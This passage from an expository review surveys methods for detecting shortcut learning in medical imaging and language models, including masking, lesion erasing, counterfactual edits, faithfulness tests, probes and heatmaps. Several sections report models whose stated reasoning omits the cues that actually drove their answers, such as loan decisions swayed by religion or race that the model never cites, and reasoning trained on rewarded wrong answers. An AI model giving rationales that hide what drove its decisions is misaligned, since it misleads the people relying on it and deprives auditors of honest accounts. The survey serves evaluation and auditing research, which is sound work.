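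Some legitimate signs of disease remained in the altered films. An enlarged heart is still visible when only the lungs are removed, and fluid can collect at the lungs' edges. The researchers therefore asked a radiology resident to examine films with the relevant region removed. He found only 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of them an enlarged heart. Although only one person read the films, his results make it much less likely that the networks were using ordinary clinical signs in the rest of the film. Films showing only the lungs are also very strange images, which may partly explain why the networks failed on them.

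The same study also used masking to test networks that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by comparing the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with that of the hollow at its centre. A network had an AUC of 0.78 with only the disc visible, 0.58 without the disc, and 0.44 with a box over the area. These results initially suggested that the networks used the right evidence.

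But disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, and a network can measure it from the same region. Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in images of one class only, and the AUC rose to 1.0, so the network was extremely sensitive to the size of that area. The enlarged area also included a ring of retina that a naturally large disc would not have, so the test does not quite prove that disc size was the shortcut. It does show that masking can't rule out a shortcut located in the same place as the legitimate feature.

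### Erasing lesions

A black rectangle obviously hides something. Gurram and colleagues used software that fills the area of a lesion with realistic tissue instead. Their test set had 219 images with a lesion, including bowel polyps and breast and brain tumours, and 288 without one. For each lesion, they made an erased image and a control image in which the software filled an area of the same shape elsewhere. They call the main measure the evidence sensitivity gap:

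ESG = P(denied | lesion erased) − P(denied | control edit),

where "denied" means that the model answered that the finding was absent or referred the case to a doctor. A model that denies every finding gets zero, and so does one that denies a finding whenever it detects editing.

Nine commercial VLMs, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, answered correctly on 83–89% of the images with an intact lesion. They still reported the finding on 41–62% of the erased images, and their ESG was between 0.27 and 0.47. No model reported a finding when shown a plain grey image, so the models must have been responding to something left in the erased images rather than to the question alone.

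The models may have kept reporting some findings because the erasing left the lesion visible. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of the erased images without knowing which images had been edited, and still saw the finding in 16. The nine models reported the finding 43.3% of the time on the other 20 images (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%), compared with 64.6% on those 16. Many questions also asked only whether there was "an abnormality", and "yes" is correct if the patient has another one. When the question named the finding, the models reported 38–54% of the erased lesions. The effect is smaller than in the headline figures, but it is still large.

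Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on images edited in this way. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions, far fewer than any of the commercial models. They then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos. Each pair came from the same patient, with a polyp in one frame and none in the other. The model did no better on these pairs than the one they had started from. A developer who tested only on edited images would have thought the problem was solved. A later version, which also trained on unedited frames, did much better on unedited pairs from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

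### Generating a different version of the same film

Some suspected shortcuts affect the whole image, so an auditor can't cut them out. One example is the view, which is usually front to back when a patient is too ill to stand and back to front otherwise. The two kinds of film look different throughout. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) describes RadCF, a generative model that redraws a film as it might have looked with another view, age or sex, or with or without fluid around the lungs.

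It follows a three-step procedure from the causality researcher Judea Pearl. Suppose a film is *x* = *g*(*p*, *u*), where *p* is its recorded attributes, such as the view, and *u* is everything else about the patient and the scan. The model first estimates *u* from the film and its attributes. It then changes the view, which turns *p* into *p*′. Finally, it computes the new film, *x*′ = *g*(*p*′, *u*), with *u* unchanged.

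Xing and colleagues planted a link between view and fluid in the training data for ten classifiers, at ten strengths. Redrawing a film in the other view changed the prediction about fluid 11% of the time with no link and 47% of the time with the strongest link. The AUC on real films stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 throughout, so it did little to reveal the shortcut.

The classifier with the 11% rate had no planted reason to rely on the view, so some of the changes in its predictions probably came from flaws in the edit. After RadCF changed the view, a separate classifier agreed with the original label for fluid on only 72.6% of the films. That separate classifier makes mistakes of its own, but the edit may well have added or removed fluid in some films. The rise to 47% is more convincing because all ten classifiers were tested with the same editing method. An auditor with a single finished model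 has no such comparison, and would at least need to know how often the edit changes the predictions of a model that doesn't use the view.

Researchers check generated edits in four ways. An edit that changes no attributes should return the original film (composition), and so should changing an attribute and then changing it back (reversibility). Separate classifiers should detect a change in the intended attribute but not in the others (effectiveness). The edited films should also resemble real ones (realism).

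### Edits that change too much, and shortcuts nobody suspected

General image generators do badly on these checks. Xing and colleagues asked SDXL, a text-to-image model, to add or remove fluid around the lungs. A classifier then recognised the patient's recorded sex in only 68% of the edited films, compared with about 97% for three editors designed for chest X-rays. If a diagnosis changed after such an edit, nobody could tell whether the fluid or the apparent sex was responsible. *RoentMod* (2025) mentions a similar problem, that editing can accidentally add medical devices, and notes that the RadEdit editor limits this by changing only an area that a person has drawn. This method can be used to edit a lesion or a marker, but not to change the view.

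An edit that passes all four checks can still alter something nobody recorded. RadCF assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the attributes and the image, and Xing and colleagues accept that this is probably false for real data. Suppose one hospital takes most of the front-to-back films, but hospital isn't a recorded attribute. A generator trained on those films may learn to add that hospital's marker whenever it changes the view to front-to-back. A classifier that relied on the marker would then seem to rely on the view.

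Unnatural-looking edits are a problem mainly when there is no control edit. If a model changes its answer when someone hides the evidence but not when they make the same edit elsewhere in the image, the edit's strangeness probably doesn't explain the change. Pairs of unedited images from the same patient avoid this problem, but they are scarce, and the two images can differ in many ways besides the evidence.

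A shortcut that nobody suspects has no equivalent control, because swapping a marker tests only whether the model relies on that marker. Masking needs less foresight, since the auditor only has to know where the legitimate evidence is, but it may not identify what the model used instead. Sourget and colleagues found that some networks relied on the edges of the film for no apparent reason. A noise pattern from a particular scanner would be even harder to identify, because it covers the whole film and can't be masked separately.

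Erasing the legitimate evidence can also miss a shortcut that works together with it. If a model treats a faint shadow as pneumonia only on films with A's marker, erasing the shadow changes its answer just as it would change a sound model's. An auditor would discover that the marker matters only if they thought to change it.

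## Testing reliance by changing the text or the reasoning

Text is easier to edit than an image because an auditor can add a word to a patient's notes without leaving blurred pixels or a black rectangle. The auditor can then search the model's explanation for that word, so a single experiment can test both whether the answer depends on a feature and whether the rationale discloses it. The hint experiments did this with cues that mostly pointed to a particular answer. The tests below use words and facts that might occur in ordinary inputs, so these cues resemble learned shortcuts more closely.

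### Inserting a word and reading the explanation

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the counterfactual test, in which the tester inserts one or more words into an input. If the model's label changes and its new explanation contains none of those words, the explanation counts as unfaithful. In one NLI item, the premise described a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis was "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral". When the tester inserted "blue" before "suit" in the hypothesis, the model answered "contradiction" and explained that "A man is not a tall person". The new label was reasonable, but the explanation counts as unfaithful because it doesn't mention "blue".

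The researchers tried up to 32 insertions per item, half of them random adjectives and adverbs and half written by a trained editing model. They tested four set-ups of a small language model on three datasets. In the worst set-up for each dataset, they found an unfaithful explanation for 37% to 59% of items. More attempts would probably have found more, so these figures indicate how easily a tester can find an unfaithful explanation rather than how often a model gives one.

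A second test builds a new input from the reasons in the model's explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer. In one example, a model answered "neutral" and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered "entailment", so its stated reason did not support its original label.

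An inserted word can also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to a different part of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues accept this and argue that the explanation should mention the word anyway. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) raise a broader objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. The process behind a prediction is usually unknown, and they argue that many such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. This objection matters less to someone looking for a shortcut, because they can observe directly that a word changed the answer and that the explanation left it out.

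### How far the answer moved

A model can pass the counterfactual test by repeating its whole input as the explanation, since the explanation will then always mention the inserted word. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out this loophole and also notes that the test only counts insertions that change the top label. An insertion that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% therefore counts, but one that raises it from 1% to 49% is ignored.

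They measure the size of the change by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before (*P*) and after (*Q*) the insertion:

TVD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|,

where the sum runs over the possible labels *x*. With two labels, the move from 49% to 51% has a distance of 0.02, and the move from 1% to 49% has a distance of 0.48. Their measure, the correlational counterfactual test, is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 if it does, 0 if not). Repeating the input no longer helps, because a high score requires the model to mention influential words more often than unimportant ones.

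The two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. When Llama 2 70B answered first and then explained, its explanations left out 24% of the words that changed its answer on a set of common-sense questions, and 29% on an NLI dataset. The common-sense explanations looked more faithful by that measure. But their score on the correlation measure was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for NLI, because they repeated much of the question and so mentioned most inserted words whether or not they mattered. The same problem arises with a radiology model that mentions every visible chest drain.

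According to Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, the correlation also has a weakness, because it depends on how often insertions change the answer. If a model mentions 80% of the words that changed its answer and 20% of those that did not, the correlation is 0.60 when half of all insertions change the answer. It is only about 0.17 when 1.4% do, which was the rate for one model on one of their datasets. They therefore ask each model for explanations of several lengths and calculate an AUC for how well a mention identifies the words that mattered. The AUC does not depend on how often answers change.

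Across 75 models, larger and more accurate ones scored higher. But the tasks tested ordinary common sense, where a capable model has little need for evidence that people would reject. The researchers warn that these tasks may overestimate faithfulness in cases where a model does use such evidence.

Even on these tasks, Qwen2.5-72B gave a rationale that didn't mention the irrelevant word that had changed its answer. The text described an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and the question was whether he was outdoors. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the building was described as "greyish", the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained that a man sweeping the ground must be outdoors.

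A fact such as a patient's age can appear in several places in a medical record, so single words are a crude unit for testing its influence. *Walk the Talk* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how much each whole concept in a question affects the model's answers. It defines an explanation as faithful to the extent that the concepts it presents as influential are the ones with the largest effects. The paper applies this method to three language models and two question-answering datasets. The comparison also shows which concepts a model tends to leave out of its explanations, which a single overall score would not show.

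### Letting a language model propose the factors

In all these tests, a person or a random process has to choose what to change. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated that choice in *Biases in the Blind Spot* for decisions about whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student to a university.

For each task, software sorted the inputs into ten groups by similarity and took three from each. OpenAI's o3 read these 30 inputs, without seeing any decisions, and proposed factors that might influence a biased reader. It also wrote instructions for adding each factor to an input and for removing it. A second model used these instructions to write a pair of versions of each input, and a third model checked a sample of the pairs for unintended differences.

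The model under test then made a decision on each version and gave its reasoning. The researchers looked for factors that systematically changed the model's decisions but that it didn't cite as reasons. They dropped a factor if the model cited it in more than 30% of its responses to the original inputs, or in more than 30% of the cases where its decision flipped between the two versions.

To decide whether a factor had an effect, they used McNemar's test, which considers only the flipped pairs. Let *b* be the number of cases accepted only with the factor present, and *c* the number accepted only with it absent. If the factor has no effect, flips should be about equally common in both directions. The statistic is

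χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Testing 100 useless factors at that level would produce about five false discoveries, so the researchers divided the 5% by the number of factors tested. In the loan task, 84 factors remained for Claude Sonnet 4 after the first filter, and each had to reach a significance level of about 0.0006. The software also tested the factors in stages, on growing samples, with much stricter thresholds early on to allow for the repeated checks.

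Seven models took part: Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3.

| Task | Inputs | Uncited factors that raised acceptance (number of models) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | Female gender (5), name or other sign of Black identity (5), fluent Spanish (1) |
| Loans | 2,500 | Female gender (5), good English (3), formal tone (2), minority ethnicity (2), minority religion (1) |
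| Admissions | 1,500 | Minority race or ethnicity (4), female gender (3) |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. Earlier work on the same résumés, which also examined the models' internal features, had already found the gender and race effects in hiring, but the language and tone effects were new. The project cost about $5,000 in model usage, or $97 per detected effect.

About a third of the published confidence intervals include zero, even though every factor passed a much stricter test. The intervals are too wide because the method used to compute them is designed for two independent samples and ignores the pairing. McNemar's test is more reliable here.

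### One sentence about religion

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, calling the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern. It approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion. Over 2,500 inputs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

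Arcuschin and colleagues do not give the two counts of flipped pairs for this factor, but the effect and the p-value (about 9 in 10 million) allow an estimate. Suppose the model approved 222 applications only with the minority religion and 130 only with the majority religion. The difference of 92 is 3.7% of 2,500, and

χ² = (222 − 130)² / (222 + 130) = 8,464 / 352 ≈ 24.0,

which gives almost exactly the published p-value.

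These estimated counts make the overall effect convincing, but they weaken any conclusion about a single applicant. The models sampled their responses with some randomness, so a decision could flip by chance. If all 130 flips against the minority religion were chance, about 130 of the 222 in its favour probably were too, and religion would account for only about 92 of the 352. In that case, the model was right not to cite religion in the other 260 or so, and the 12.4% understates how often it disclosed religion when religion mattered. The true rate could be as high as about 47%. Running each version several times would help separate the chance flips from the others.

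The opposite framings recur. Claude Sonnet 4 treated a janitor's stated income of $156,564 as possible fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, and as a strong income when it described him as African American. Each reading is plausible on its own, so an auditor who saw only one of the applications would have no reason to object.

Arcuschin and colleagues also compared QwQ-32B, which has extra training in reasoning, with a standard model built on the same base. In the loan task, the citation filter removed 97.0% of the significant factors for QwQ-32B and 97.2% for the standard model, leaving three uncited factors for each. Chua and Evans, by contrast, found that reasoning models disclose a professor's hint much more often than other models. Training in reasoning may therefore help models report a conspicuous hint without helping them report habits they learned in training, though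 the QwQ-32B comparison covers only one pair of models and one task.

### Judges, thresholds and unclean edits

Another language model, GPT-5-mini, labelled whether each response cited a factor. Two of the researchers labelled 100 responses by hand, and GPT-5-mini's labels matched their consensus on 84. When the labels differed, GPT-5-mini had more often marked a citation that the researchers hadn't than missed one they had, so the method probably misses some uncited factors. What should count as citing a factor is also unclear. The formal definition includes dismissing the factor, but the discussion of limitations treats it as a mistake to count a response in which Grok described an applicant's heritage as irrelevant to the loan.

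The 30% threshold is arbitrary, but few results depend on its exact value, since only 8% of the factors tested on flipped pairs had citation rates between 20% and 40%. A bigger problem is that the first filter removes factors before anyone measures their effect. In admissions, Grok cited applicants' perceived minority status in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The paper states that the bias works identically in both models, but it never measured the effect in Grok because the filter had already removed the factor. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a factor should measure the factor's effect before checking whether the model discloses it.

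Many edits changed more than intended. The check on the paired versions removed 235 of 556 proposed factors. Age in the hiring task was one of them, because the edits that made applicants seem older also gave them more experience. Some edits with unintended changes probably passed the check. In the published example for formal tone, the applicant in the casual version wants a loan to "take a nice vacation", while the applicant in the formal version wants to take a holiday with the family. Gemma 3 27B approved only the formal version, and the mention of a family could have contributed.

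Even a clear result doesn't establish that a factor is a shortcut. Fluent Spanish could be useful in some jobs, and the software's user has to judge whether it is relevant.

To check the method against known answers, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants and either hide or state the reason. The method detected 34 of 40 hidden preferences and correctly filtered out all 40 stated ones. But they told the model to always approve or reject on that basis, a far stronger preference than the effects of a few points found elsewhere. The preferences also came from the list of factors the software had already proposed, so the check could not measure how often the software would miss one.

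That gap would matter more in radiology. A language model that read 30 referral notes might well propose the patient's age or ward as a factor, but it probably wouldn't propose a scanner's noise pattern, because the notes don't contain it. Auditors can add their own candidates to the list, such as attributes that a data audit has flagged.

### Editing the model's own reasoning

Another kind of test changes the reasoning the model has already written and leaves the input unchanged. Siegel and colleagues call an explanation causally faithful only if it reflects how the model decided and the model's answer depends on it.

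Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, test this dependence in medical VLMs with a method called CoT-Mediate. They gave LLaVA-Med and MedGemma 1,000 questions each about radiology images and based their main results on the closed questions, most of which had yes-or-no answers. GPT-4o-mini changed one clinical detail in each rationale, such as the side of the body or whether a finding was present, and stated which answer the edited text implied. For example, if a rationale described an enlarged heart, changing "enlarged" to "normal" would imply a "no" to a question about enlargement.

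The score is the share of eligible questions where the model's answer changed to the one the edited text implied. A question was eligible if that answer differed from the one the model gave with its original reasoning. The researchers supplied the edited text either as outside evidence in the prompt or as the model's own preceding words, with only the answer left to write.

| Edited reasoning | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
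|---|---|---|
| Supplied as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Placed as the model's own words | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Own words, presence or absence of a finding | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Own words, left or right side | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning changed at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the clinical content. Whether an edit appeared as the model's own words or as evidence mattered greatly for LLaVA-Med and only slightly for MedGemma, which followed 42 edits only as its own words and 24 only as evidence. McNemar's statistic for those counts is 18²/66, or 4.9, and the exact test gives p = 0.036. The left-right results come from only 29 and 38 questions, but errors about the side of the body can lead to surgery on the wrong side.

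The high scores may partly reflect simple consistency between the answer and the text before it. LLaVA-Med's rationales averaged 11 words and often nearly stated the answer, so if a rationale had been edited to say that the heart is normal, answering that it is enlarged would contradict it. GPT-4o-mini also labelled which answer each edit implied, and no radiologist checked the labels.

Bhowal and Mahanta argue that a high-scoring model's reasoning is what produced its answer, but a shortcut could have produced that reasoning. For example, given a chest film with a faint shadow, a model might write "opacity" if the film has hospital A's marker and "clear lungs" if it has hospital B's, then always give the answer that follows from what it wrote.

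| Marker | Rationale | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Opacity", written by the model | Pneumonia |
| A | Edited to "clear lungs" | No pneumonia |
| B | "Clear lungs", written by the model | No pneumonia |
| B | Edited to "opacity" | Pneumonia |

This model would score 100% on CoT-Mediate, even though the marker determines its diagnosis on every such film. Changing the marker while keeping the old rationale would not reveal the problem either, because the answer would follow that rationale. The auditor has to change the marker and let the model write a new rationale.

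A low score is equally hard to interpret. If the answer stays the same after the model's text is edited, Bhowal and Mahanta treat that as a sign of a shortcut, but a model that recognised a real opacity directly from the image would also keep its answer.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a text-only test. A model makes the smallest edit to an explanation that would reverse the answer, and the test checks what answer the edited explanation leads to on its own. This can show whether the wording of an explanation supports its answer. Because the test leaves out the original input, it can't detect a shortcut in that input.

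### Answers settled too early

If a model takes its answer from a shortcut and then writes a justification, it may be confident in the answer before the reasoning has done any work. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, use this premature commitment as a warning sign. They stop the model after each reasoning step, force it to begin its answer, and record its probabilities for the next token. Its confidence after step *t* is

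*C*ₜ = −H(next token | reasoning up to step *t*),

which is highest when the model is certain what comes next. They plot this over the whole chain of thought and use the area under the curve as a score, so a model that is confident from the start scores higher than one that becomes confident gradually.

They tested three small language models on mathematics and code, in settings where they knew the shortcut. In one, the prompt stated that a Stanford professor favoured the correct answer. In another, training had taught the model that the question's number was the answer. In these two settings, they labelled a response a shortcut if the answer was right with the hint and wrong without it. In a third, training rewarded certain wrong answers, such as any multiple of 5 in mathematics, and they labelled a response a shortcut if the flawed marking scheme accepted it but a correct one did not.

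The score separated shortcuts from other responses with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.95 in mathematics and 0.64 to 0.77 in code. GPT-4o, which only read the reasoning, did worse. In mathematics, its F1 score was 0.59 to 0.66, compared with 0.73 to 0.95 for the confidence method. F1 combines the share of shortcuts caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The comparison somewhat favours the confidence method, because the researchers chose its threshold on similar labelled examples, which an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut would not have.

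Early confidence is suspicious in mathematics because the researchers chose problems hard enough that these small models should need several steps to solve them. It would be less suspicious in a model that can solve the same problems without writing anything down. A sound VLM could be confident of pneumonia before writing its first word if the chest film shows an obvious opacity, and the method would wrongly flag it. The method could also miss a model that becomes confident only after writing "opacity", if the marker led it to write that word.

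## Looking inside the model: heatmaps, probes and internal features

Counterfactual tests find only the shortcuts that someone thinks to test for. An auditor who has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can also examine how the model gets from the film to the answer, and may find a shortcut that nobody suspected. Heatmaps show which parts of the image the output is sensitive to, probes show what the model encodes, and changing the model's internal activity can show what the answer depends on.

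### How a heatmap works

The simplest heatmap uses the gradient. For each pixel *x*ᵢ, software calculates

∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ,

the rate at which the model's pneumonia score *S* would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives the result for all 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 film, and the software colours each pixel accordingly. If the model simply computed *S* = 3*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂, the map would show the first pixel as 30 times as important as the second.

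Real networks are not linear, so the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to one film. If hospital A's marker has already pushed the score as high as it can go, making the marker slightly brighter changes nothing. The map could then fail to highlight the marker, even though swapping it would reverse the diagnosis. Integrated gradients addresses this problem by adding up the gradients over a series of images running from a blank one to the full film. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at a late layer, which gives a coarser map. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network and produces crisp, detailed pictures.

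A sharp heatmap may have little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't describe what the network learned. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. The integrated gradients maps changed only partly. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the originals. The Guided Backpropagation maps did not change, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no model.

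### Do heatmaps reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

A map can pass this test and still not help anyone find a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three shortcuts (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag "MGH" went with the youngest age group. To confirm that the flawed networks relied on the shortcut, the researchers added it to other images. This moved more than 85% of them into the linked class, compared with less than 10% for the sound networks.

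They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. On their scale, identical heatmaps score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

| Heatmap of a hand X-ray with a tag | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad (averages maps of noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

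The maps resembled the ideal one almost as closely when the network didn't rely on the tag as when it did. Guided Backpropagation scored highest in both columns, as expected of a method that picks out sharp edges. A highlighted tag is therefore only weak evidence that the network relies on it, but it is a reason to try swapping the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background. A map can highlight a tag only on a film that has one, so the auditor also has to look at films with tags.

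The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some had been warned about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
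| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who had not been warned, because a median of 3 is not a rejection. That is a fair verdict on the tools as a safeguard, but the heatmaps did carry some useful information, since they lowered the median for the flawed model by a point and left the median for the sound one unchanged. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also found substantial information about shortcuts in such explanations, often in a form that people could not perceive.

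Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) were more optimistic in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area in chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart. Using only X-rays where the shortcut changed the prediction, they measured how many of the shortcut's pixels were among the 10% ranked highest by each heatmap. Guided Backpropagation again scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the shortcut. SHAP did very well on the tag. It divides the image into patches, alters them in many combinations and records how the output changes, so it is closer to an automated masking test than to a gradient. Sourget and colleagues chose SHAP because of these results and allowed 1,000 runs of the network for each explanation.

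SHAP did worse on the thin bright lines, which its patches fit badly. Attri-Net, a classifier designed to base its decisions on visible maps, gave the most balanced results, but an auditor can't add that design to a finished model. Sun and colleagues also knew where the shortcut was and used software to score the maps. Their results show that some maps highlight a visible shortcut, but they don't show that a person who didn't expect one would recognise it.

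### The right region and the wrong feature

A heatmap shows only location, and a shortcut can be in the same place as the legitimate evidence. The glaucoma network that responded to optic disc size is one example. Chest drains are another, because a drain often crosses the collapsed lung. A heatmap that highlights this area would look right whether the network had detected the collapse or the drain.

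A network can also recognise the hospital from the lungs themselves. Zech and colleagues found that most individual regions of an NIH film were enough to identify its source. If a network used the scanner's texture in the lower right lung, the heatmap would highlight that area. A radiologist who then read a rationale citing an opacity there might take the heatmap as confirmation, although neither the heatmap nor the rationale would show which property of the region the network had used.

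Heatmaps are more useful when they highlight something that should be irrelevant. The heatmaps for the COVID-19 detectors often highlighted letters at the edge of the X-ray, which DeGrave and colleagues could then swap between images to test whether the detectors relied on them.

### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Nobody can study the heatmap of every image in a large dataset. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, had software sort them into groups. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's score among the pixels by working backwards through the network. Each neuron *j* passes its relevance *R*ⱼ to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

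*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ,

where *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of input *i*. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2.

The software shrinks the maps to a common size, groups similar ones and checks whether any groups are clearly distinct. A person then looks at examples from each group. One classifier's maps for horse photographs fell into four groups. In one group, the maps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted a source tag in the corner, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

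The aeroplane photographs are better evidence that grouping the maps helps, because the researchers had already noticed the tag on individual maps. A neural network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from the padding that software added to make the images square. This padding was usually plain blue when the picture showed sky. The researchers missed this shortcut when they inspected maps by hand but found it when they grouped them, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

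This method would suit Hospital A's marker, because the marker appears in a similar place on many films. A noise pattern that covers the whole film would probably not form a separate group. In later work from the same research circle, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that shortcuts are also widespread in models trained without labels, which include many foundation models. A developer who builds on such a model can therefore inherit a shortcut before training on any diagnoses.

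### Probes: encoded, but not necessarily used

A probe can detect information that has no particular location in the image. To build a linear probe for which hospital a film came from, an auditor runs films through the unchanged model and records its internal activity *z*, a list of perhaps 768 numbers, for each film. The auditor then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w*·*z* + *b* is high for films from hospital A and low for films from hospital B. If the probe also distinguishes the hospitals on new films, the model encodes the hospital.

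Probes can recover attributes that doctors struggle to see. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a chest X-ray model encoded patients' sex, age and race more accurately than three experienced radiologists could identify them. This doesn't show that the model's diagnoses depend on race, as Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*.

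Suppose a model represents each film by two numbers and computes its disease score as *z*₁ + *z*₂. *z*₁ tends to be larger than *z*₂ for patients from one group and smaller for patients from the other, so a probe can identify the group from *z*₁ − *z*₂. But a film with the values 3 and 1 has the same disease score as one with the values 1 and 3, so this difference has no effect on the diagnosis.

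Glocker and colleagues compare a probe to a medical test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. On this view, failing to find a feature shows that the model doesn't use it, while finding one leaves the question open. But a negative result from a linear probe can't rule out use, because a model can store information in a form that no weighted sum recovers. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied methods that remove the linear trace of the background from a bird classifier, and a nonlinear probe could still recover the background with an AUC of 0.842.

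Gaps in performance between groups aren't enough to establish whether a model has learned a shortcut either. In one of Glocker and colleagues' datasets, the model wrongly labelled 23% of Black patients' abnormal films "no finding", compared with 20% for White patients. When the researchers resampled the test set to balance race, age and disease rates, both figures were 20%. The model hadn't changed, so the original difference probably came from the mix of patients in the test set. For fluid around the lungs, part of the difference remained after resampling.

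In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured both the encoding and the use of patient attributes on the same 230,697 chest X-rays from one Boston hospital. For each of 24 attributes, they subtracted the part of the model's activity that the attribute could predict linearly. They then retrained a simple classifier for each of ten findings and recorded how far its AUC fell.

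| Attribute | AUC of a probe for the attribute | Fall in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The attribute that was easiest to decode mattered least. The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding in the data explained about half of the variation in the falls, which supports starting an audit by tabulating the data. Heart failure can enlarge the heart and fill the lungs with fluid, so it is hardly a shortcut, and removing its trace also removes legitimate evidence.

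Because the researchers retrained the classifier each time, the test measures whether a classifier can do without the information, not whether the original one used it. The removal was also incomplete, since a nonlinear probe could still identify sex with an AUC of 0.97. A separate check with nonlinear removal on five attributes gave the same ranking, with sex and race at the bottom.

### Shortcut testing

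Brown and colleagues tested whether a model uses an attribute by changing how strongly the model encodes it. Their networks had two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age. During training, they multiplied the age output's influence on the shared layers by a chosen factor. A positive factor made those layers encode age more strongly, and a negative factor reduced the age information in them. They trained five networks at each of 25 factors, which produced 125 networks that encoded age to different degrees.

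They then checked whether networks that encoded age more strongly also had larger differences in error rates between ages. If so, the encoding was probably contributing to those differences. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with larger differences.

| Task and attribute | Correlation | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, age, original data | 0.22 | 0.016 |
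| Same task, data with a larger age difference | 0.67 | under 0.001 |
| Same task, data balanced by age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, race | 0.47 | under 0.001 |
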